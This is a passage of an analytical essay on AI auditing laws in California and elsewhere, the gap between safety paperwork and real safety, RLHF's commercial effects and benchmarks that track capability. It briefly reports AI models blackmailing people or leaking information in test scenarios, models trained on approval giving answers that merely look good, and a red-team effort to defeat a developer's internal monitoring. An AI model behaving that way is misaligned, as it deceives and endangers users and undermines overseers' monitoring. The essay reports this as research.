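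In California, the idea became Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which lawmakers rewrote several times. Early versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), let the attorney general approve private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This liability shield made certification attractive to developers, but lawmakers deleted it when they replaced the private certifiers with independent verification organisations (IVOs) under a new state commission.

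The final bill also dropped the commission, which in July 2026 was to have seven members, including an accountant. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for everything from health care to transport, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final bill gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, with working groups to advise it.

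Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California bill on 9 September 2026, without the proposed liability shield. AI Frontiers' account of these plans, published that summer, wrongly reported that the bill had failed. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the injured person doesn't start at a disadvantage.

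The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation qualifies as an IVO and how it can lose that status. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO can take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Every IVO must report each year on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence.

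California's framework adopts Hadfield's idea of private verifiers but, unlike her proposal, doesn't require companies to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible". Applicants to become IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods for the agency to judge, so it could give an easy test and a hard one the same official status.

### California's register of auditors

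Under a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 must first join a state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits assess the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, a description of its services and methods, and any certificates it holds, and pays an annual fee. It doesn't have to take an exam. Customers will be able to read the auditor's description of its methods, but registration won't mean that anyone has checked its competence, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

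The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors can't assess their own work, and a team must together have the skills the audit requires. Nobody may discuss a job with the company while auditing it. This last rule would keep someone in the position of the METR team member who was in job talks with Anthropic off a covered audit. AEF-1, the evaluators' own checklist, has no such ban. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor can start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends.

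Accountants must register like everyone else, but the law treats a licensed accountant or firm as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. This arrangement could be sensible, since accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest and would otherwise have to follow two sets. Their profession's standards also require them to be competent for the job or to bring in people who are. But the board's expertise is in accounting, and it may struggle to recognise a bad test of a model's ability to deceive people.

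Other interested groups also helped shape the two laws. The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, testified for an early version of AB 1405. Technology trade groups opposed that version in 2025, arguing that auditors should be certified professionals who are answerable for misconduct and bound to protect trade secrets. They also said AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". Their points about accountability are reasonable, but a company can also postpone audits by insisting that a fully formed profession exist first.

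California has moved faster to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. In July 2026, the Assembly committee found that several bills would have required developers to hire auditors, but none had become law with that requirement intact. The register will open a year after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, so the first auditors working under the Illinois law will already have set many of the field's practices.

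### What the state's advisers want next

In November, California's government proposed adding the missing duty. Newsom had ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September, and the Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts: Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI safety institute; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

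*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a review that recommends the state set minimum standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check those companies while they train, release and run their models. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit how far companies use AI to design the next AI models.

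Under SB 813, IVOs apply their own tests to companies that volunteer. The recommendations would instead make the checks mandatory and have IVOs use a minimum standard written by the state, which would make it harder for companies to shop for an easy one. The announcement doesn't settle who would choose and pay the testers. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

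### Other states and Congress

Virginia postponed its decision with a 2026 law, HB 797, that directs the legislature's technology commission to study AI auditors and recommend how to license them. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. Connecticut's pilot should produce some evidence on how IVOs behave, though a handful of volunteers may not be typical. Ohio legislators have proposed their own scheme. TechNet, a technology trade group, complains that developers could face several incompatible sets of "best practices". The complaint is fair, and American boilermakers had the same problem until engineers wrote a common code in 1914–15.

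A federal licence could settle who may audit AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), review their reports and revoke the licences of bad ones. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach, but Congress has passed neither bill.

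Licensing at that level would be a lot of work for an agency as small as CAISI. If CAISI couldn't recheck audits itself, it would have to judge verifiers by their paperwork. Anthropic has proposed that the government explore licensing evaluators and also provide public or pooled funding for them, which would address a problem that licensing doesn't.

### Keeping out bad auditors without keeping out critics

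Members of a licensed profession have an interest in keeping standards high, because one bad practitioner damages everyone's reputation, and in keeping their numbers low, because they can then charge more. Accounting provides evidence on both.

After the reforms of 2002, more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing public companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that these firms had generally done worse work than those that stayed, and that their former clients got better audits from their new auditors. Inspections by the new oversight board had driven out weak firms. Raising the entry requirements worked less well. American states gradually began to require 150 hours of university credit for an accountant's licence, about a year more than before. John Barrios (2022) used the different dates of adoption to measure the rule's effect, and found that it reduced the number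 of people entering the profession, including the number of strong candidates. Those who qualified under the new rule did no better in their careers than those who had qualified under the old one.

These studies favour light entry requirements and frequent inspection. California's entry requirements are light, but it lacks frequent inspection. The state can investigate a registered auditor after somebody reports it, but AB 1405 doesn't require anybody to recheck a sample of audits. An auditor that passes everyone is unlikely to attract complaints, since its clients are happy and outsiders don't see its evidence.

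California's law is less of a threat to academics and campaigners than a strict licence would be, but it could still affect them. Many of the best-known audits of AI came from people who had no auditing credentials or permission from the company, and who did not depend on it for fees or repeat work. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis programs from outside the companies that made them. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and reported that it rated black defendants as riskier than comparable white ones. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company later confirmed it.

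Most work of this kind appears to fall outside AB 1405, because it tests what a product does rather than the company's internal controls. But the ban covers anyone who conducts a covered audit, paid or not. Suppose an employee leaks documents to a civil rights group, which publishes an assessment of whether the company's controls against bias comply with state law. The company could argue that the group needed to register. If it did, the group would also have to show that it had no relationship that might impair its objectivity, and a history of campaigning against the company might count against it.

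The registration fee could also keep some auditors out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million, 100 registered auditors would each pay $50,000, and 1,000 would each pay $5,000. An accounting firm could easily pay either amount, but a university laboratory might not register at $50,000. The law caps total fees at the cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge small and unpaid auditors less.

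Official status could also help outsiders get access to company records. A company can refuse them now, but would find it harder to refuse state-approved auditors if the law gave those auditors a right of access. SB 813 lets universities and non-profits apply to become IVOs, but gives them no such right. California could protect critics who prefer to stay outside the system by exempting unpaid, published research from the register.

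## When does safety work stop making anything safer?

A qualified, honest auditor can follow every rule and still leave a technology as dangerous as before. Sociologists, an accounting scholar and two safety researchers have given four explanations for this. Each places the failure somewhere different and so suggests a different remedy.

### Four explanations

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often create an office or a policy because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have one. The daily work then goes on much as before, a separation that Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Schools, one of their examples, take great care over teachers' credentials and pupils' grades but seldom inspect what happens in the classroom. Close inspection might expose the gap between policy and practice, so people tend to assume in good faith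 that everyone is doing their job.

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor can't watch everything a hospital does, so they examine its targets, records and internal reviews. If the hospital has no such records, it must create them. Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. The records may have little to do with the work, as in Meyer and Rowan's account. Or the audit may change the work too much, because staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record. For example, nurses might spend time charting patients' pain instead of relieving it.

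The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what courts do with such records. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do, so they wrote policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to these measures more over time.

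In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety work, which is what people do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments and safety meetings, from how safe the job is. Managers usually assume that safety work makes the job safer, but often nobody has checked. Safety work also reassures customers and satisfies regulators, so it can continue for years without reducing any danger, though the people who do it may be sincere.

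An invented example shows how the explanations differ. An AI developer sets up a committee to review the safety of each new model.

| Explanation | How the committee fails |
|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | The sales team sets the launch date, and the committee approves the model afterwards |
| Power | The committee counts completed tests, so staff run many quick ones and stop investigating odd behaviour that fits no form |
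| Edelman | Somebody harmed by the model sues, and the judge takes the committee's existence as proof of reasonable care |
| Rae and Provan | Members write long, careful risk assessments that have no bearing on how the model behaves |

Inspecting the real work more closely would expose the first failure, but it could worsen the second if inspectors add paperwork. Judges could address the third by asking for evidence that the committee had ever stopped anything. Dropping useless work would fix the fourth, but few safety managers will propose it because they would get the blame if an accident followed.

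### The Karachi factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Its main customer was the German discount chain KiK. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions published by an American non-profit, Social Accountability International. A Pakistani subcontractor had carried out the inspection for RINA.

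SA8000 covers health and safety as well as child labour, pay and working hours, so the certificate implied that somebody had considered the risk of fire. But the factory had iron bars on its windows, locked exits and a wooden mezzanine built without permission. Managers could have unlocked the doors for the inspectors' visit, but the bars and the mezzanine would have been harder to hide.

Poor inspection is a simpler explanation for this case than Power's, which does not fit well because an inspector needs no special records to notice a barred window. A certifier paid by its client also has little reason to be strict. Meyer and Rowan do more to explain why nobody else noticed. RINA relied on its subcontractor, the accreditation body relied on RINA, and buyers could rely on the certificate. Each could point to somebody else's check without having looked at the doors.

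In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire, which prosecutors linked to an extortion demand. KiK has stressed the arson in its defence, but workers need a way out of a burning building no matter who started the fire. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, simulated the fire and concluded that inadequate precautions in the building's design and management had led to the deaths.

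One fire can't show that SA8000 certificates are worthless, because a careful certifier that approves thousands of factories will still have some that burn. The case against this certificate is stronger, because the inspectors missed obvious dangers.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, gives evidence about a whole system of checks. Employers may not use the software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

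The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If the software recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could therefore report 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

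*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

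The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one of them needs an audit, and each judges for itself whether its use is covered. An employer with no report online might also use no such software, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report on a page that the students never found. Missing notices don't prove a violation either, since employers may send them to applicants by email.

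Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt from the law or breaking it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results also look too good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that mark. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

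An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for not publishing, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency win a much larger discrimination case. If employers with bad results tend to keep them private, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

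Edelman's explanation partly fits this case. The vague law let employers decide what it required, much as the Civil Rights Act had. But the employers in Edelman's research showed their policies to judges, while some in New York apparently kept their audits private. This is probably because a policy against discrimination makes an employer look good in court, while the impact ratio in an audit can be evidence against the employer.

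The city did little to find the employers that stayed silent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and whether employers had posted the results properly.

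All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the exercise could not have caught an employer that had published none. The department relied on complaints to find those employers. When state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

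The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point carries little weight because the department waited for complaints and received few. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the possible breaches the state had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did.

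Even perfect enforcement would not show whether the audits made hiring fairer. Nobody measured how the software treated applicants before the law, the city does not collect the reports in one place, and nobody publishes a similar ratio for human recruiters. Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so a fifth of the ratios were missing, mostly those for indigenous groups. Rae and Provan describe this gap between safety work and safety. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

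### Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells compliance software. Two students founded it after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, and it was soon valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It offered to prepare companies in days for a SOC 2 report on their security controls.

In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused the company Delve of selling the appearance of security (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). They alleged that Delve gave customers invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed the reports without checking them.

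The group's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about scanning devices for threats in 493 of them. Some drafts contained test results and the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems. Rows with random letters typed in as the company's name had produced draft reports containing the same letters.

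Of those 494 reports, 259 were of the more demanding type, in which an auditor tests whether security measures worked over a period, here about three months. All 259 stated that certain measures could not be tested because nothing had happened that required their use. For example, supposedly none of the 259 companies had lost a customer.

That is unlikely. If each company had a 99 per cent chance of losing no customers in three months, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about 7 per cent. If each company's chance were 95 per cent, still generous for a young business, the chance for all 259 would be less than one in 500,000.

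Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports and only helps customers implement the requirements. Delve added in a later statement that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. It has also accused the group of fabricating claims and picking out unflattering screenshots, and it says that every compliance platform uses policy templates.

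In a December 2025 email to customers, Delve's chief executive called the accusations false but said that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. That is evidence that the leak was authentic. Templates could innocently explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words.

Templates are a weaker explanation for test results that existed before the auditor had anything to test. Delve's defence would hold if auditors had checked and corrected the drafts before signing. DeepDelver says they didn't, and that the final report for one customer, Ziina, differed from its draft only in the added signature. Outsiders could test this by comparing more final reports with their drafts. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver had not independently verified the allegations when he wrote about the case in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*,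 but he thought them specific enough to take seriously.

By early April 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve. Customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x had announced they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. These decisions show a loss of confidence but are not findings of fraud. Delve promised changes and new support for customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

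If the allegations are true, fraud explains Delve's conduct, but its customers' behaviour needs a sociological explanation. The accusers, who were customers themselves, say they adopted security policies they knew to be inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. They say they also kept quiet when Delve's software showed potential buyers false claims that their company had run security tests. Some large buyers ticked a box without opening the SOC 2 report, but others asked to see the tests, and the company lost several deals.

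The buyers who ticked the box acted on the good faith that Meyer and Rowan describe. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, writes that once a supplier hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". A supplier that expects this has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, because it can make the sale just as well with a careless one.

### When a ritual becomes real

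An empty policy can still do some good later. It may create a job, and whoever takes it may believe in the work. It may also create records that others can use, or a promise that a court can enforce.

The best evidence comes from research on discrimination, the field in which Edelman worked. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, covers 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity, which a sceptic would call symbolic, did little to bring more women and black people into management. Employers that made a person or committee responsible for the results made broader progress, and their training worked better too. Employers chose their own programmes, so those that put someone in charge may have been more committed to begin with. But the findings suggest that a safety office is more likely to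 improve safety if someone in it is responsible for the results.

New York's law may also have had effects that don't show up in the number of published reports. One employer told the researchers that it had complied by no longer using hiring software for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers discuss what their software does and whether they need it. The law also gave auditors customers and experience, and the 18 published reports made it possible to notice that the results looked too good.

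Voluntary promises may become legal duties in a similar way. Some AI developers published plans for managing catastrophic risks before any law required them to, and critics could reasonably call those plans public relations. But from 2028, Illinois will be able to penalise a large developer that breaks its own plan.

This does not happen reliably. After the Karachi fire, survivors' groups used RINA's certificate as the basis for a complaint under international guidelines on business conduct. The complaint led to talks, but RINA declined to sign the resulting agreement. Enforcing a dormant rule can also cause trouble. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), by the sociologist Tim Hallett, describes a primary school that fell into turmoil when a new head began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had long ignored. While a policy stays empty, it can delay a better one, because it lets a company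 or legislature claim to have dealt with the problem.

### How to tell the difference

An outsider can start by asking whether a check ever fails anyone. Underwriters Laboratories failed about half of products on the first attempt, and Hartford's inspectors found tens of thousands of dangerous defects a year. Delve allegedly assured a customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. A high pass rate doesn't prove that the checking is bad, because the companies that ask for an audit may be the well-prepared ones. A high failure count can also mislead. American airport screeners found more than 2,600 guns in 2015, but the press reported that year that undercover government testers had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

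Planted faults give better evidence than pass rates because a tester who knows what is hidden can count what the checker misses. METR used this principle when it tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Auditors could be tested the same way, for instance with safety records that contain a few deliberate gaps. However, an auditor who finds those gaps may still overlook a danger that nobody has thought of.

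Safety work can also fail because its findings don't change decisions. Rae and colleagues use the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that makes people more confident but can't reveal that they are wrong. A developer can guard against it by writing down, before a test begins, which results would delay a launch or lead to a new safeguard. If no result would do either, the test is for show. Afterwards, outsiders could compare what the developer wrote with what it did. A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret, because a company that expects a strict test may fix its problems beforehand. Dated records of those repairs would help show whether the test prompted them or was a formality.

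Evidence on whether results predict accidents is the hardest to obtain. Suppose 1,000 certified factories have four serious fires in a year and 1,000 uncertified ones have five. The difference could easily be chance, so a buyer would learn almost nothing about fire risk from the certificate. If the numbers were one and 20, the certificate would be informative, even if part of the gap arose because careful owners are more likely to seek certification. Researchers judge credit ratings the same way, by whether borrowers later default.

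Researchers cannot yet count the gravest harms from AI to see whether safety work reduces them, but smaller incidents are more common. They could check whether models that did well in a safety test later deceived users or broke into outside systems less often than models that did badly. They would need to account for how widely people used each model, and for the fact that some safety scores rise with general ability. They would also need developers to report incidents even when the model had passed the test.

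## Does a safety industry restrain a technology or help it grow?

Safety work can make each use of a technology less dangerous and still increase the total harm. If a safeguard halves the harm from each use, total harm still rises if use more than doubles. Earlier safety industries opened markets. For example, William Merrill's inspections helped persuade insurers to cover the electrified Chicago World's Fair. AI safety research has gone further by supplying part of the product.

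### Research that became a product

Language models learn by predicting the next word of existing text, so an early model asked for a recipe might have continued with more questions instead of answering. Developers address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

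Paul Christiano, whose organisation was METR's first home, tells the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to train it on people's judgements of its actions. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this would take too much expensive human effort. At OpenAI in 2017, his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of a computer-generated substitute, and it worked surprisingly well. By 2019, a team under Geoffrey Irving had applied the method to language models. Christiano's team then refined it until it seemed ready for products, and some of its members went on to build them. ChatGPT, which used the method, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

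A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI's abilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT spread because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model on well-written sample conversations instead.

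The two came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano estimated that such an increase might bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would make it three to ten weeks. These guesses leave out the number of people who took up AI work because of ChatGPT, an effect Christiano suspected was more important.

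Christiano argues that RLHF was a net gain because researchers had to solve simple problems before they could study harder ones. A model trained on human approval may learn to produce answers that look good but aren't, and researchers can now examine this failure in real systems. Some plans for supervising more capable AI, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also build on RLHF. Critics reply that RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing its cause, and so gives companies a false sense of security.

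Defenders also say that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. If so, both the harm and the benefit of developing it early are smaller. Safety researchers gained a few years of experience with the method, and the public got capable chatbots somewhat sooner. Nobody has measured which mattered more, but the commercial effect is much easier to see because companies have since invested so much in chatbots.

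### Safety tests that measure ability

If safety research can improve a product, a better safety score may only mean that the product is better overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety test scores followed general ability. To measure general ability, they put 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then combined them using the weights that best separated the models. This "capabilities score" accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the models' test scores.

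They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings match exactly, and −100 per cent means one reverses the other. On every test below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
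| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
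| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety tests followed ability at least as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety tests they examined. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they suspect that researchers seeking grants do something similar when they describe ordinary improvements as safety research.

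One of their examples shows how a reasonable measure can go wrong. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. A common measure of this, the Brier score, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the first part of the score is zero for both. But the second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based only on the first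 part.

A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is safer with a truthful answer, even if the model is truthful only because it is more capable. But ordinary development will probably improve such a property anyway, so money for safety may do more good elsewhere. The negative correlations are more worrying because they suggest that some dangers grow as models become more capable.

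Later studies support part of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 48 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on ability tests than to one another. For example, in one test, models read that Maria and John went to the gym and are asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score may reflect general caution instead of ability or good judgement.

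The results for AI agents are less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that more knowledgeable models were better at ordinary tasks but somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between general ability and a model's tendency to use dangerous tools. Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues tested seven models, there seemed to be a strong trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18 (+0.02).

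Wang and colleagues also found that a program could do well on one test by always answering "unsafe". The test asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of them are. Such a program would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they compared. A safety firm that reported only that score could make a useless monitor look effective to buyers.

### Protection that invites risk

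Even a safeguard that works can lead people to take more risk. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence of "some increase in driver risk-taking" after the American car safety rules of the 1960s came in. According to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman claimed that the rules saved people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain.

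Suppose, as an invented example, that crashes in a city kill 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. A new device halves the chance that a crash kills someone in a car but does nothing for pedestrians. If drivers then have 20 per cent more crashes, 60 people in cars and 24 pedestrians die. Total deaths fall from 120 to 84, although pedestrians are worse off. Crashes would have to rise by 71 per cent to bring total deaths back to 120.

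Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took some extra risk, but that the benefits of safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) found a substantial effect but could not estimate it precisely. These studies disagree partly because national death rates also depend on speed limits, incomes and many other factors.

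The effect looks stronger in motor racing, where drivers gain more from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became reckless enough between 1963 and 1973 to cancel the benefit of safer cars. But according to a study cited in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers in the American racing series NASCAR, even though accidents per race increased.

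AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because they compete on speed. A company that installs a monitor may let its agents work longer unsupervised or give them access to more of its systems. This can be sensible if the monitor works as well as the company believes. The danger is greatest when the company overestimates the monitor, or when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, like the pedestrians in the example.

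### Rules that help large firms

Safety rules can also help some companies by burdening their competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome the removal of costly rules, but some feared losing them. He compared such rules to laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal alcohol while the bars were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

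The theory helps explain who supports a rule, but not whether the rule is good. The Baptists might have been right about alcohol. Yandle himself later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, can be used to test whether rules favour large firms and companies that sell compliance. Websites rely on outside suppliers for services such as advertising and counting visitors, and these suppliers often handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 websites during 2018. One week after enforcement began in May, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent and the supplier market was 17 per cent more concentrated. Websites had tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, especially Google and Facebook.

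Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, although the market for advertising suppliers remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have learned that they could safely return to their old habits. Meanwhile, the use of suppliers that help websites comply with privacy rules more than doubled, even though the overall drop in the use of suppliers lasted only months. But the use of suppliers had been growing for years before the law, so it is hard to know how high it would have been by December without it.

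Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased. By contrast, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the law appears to have reduced concentration in social media until about 2020. The evidence for a short-term advantage to large suppliers is good, but it doesn't show that privacy rules always favour large companies.

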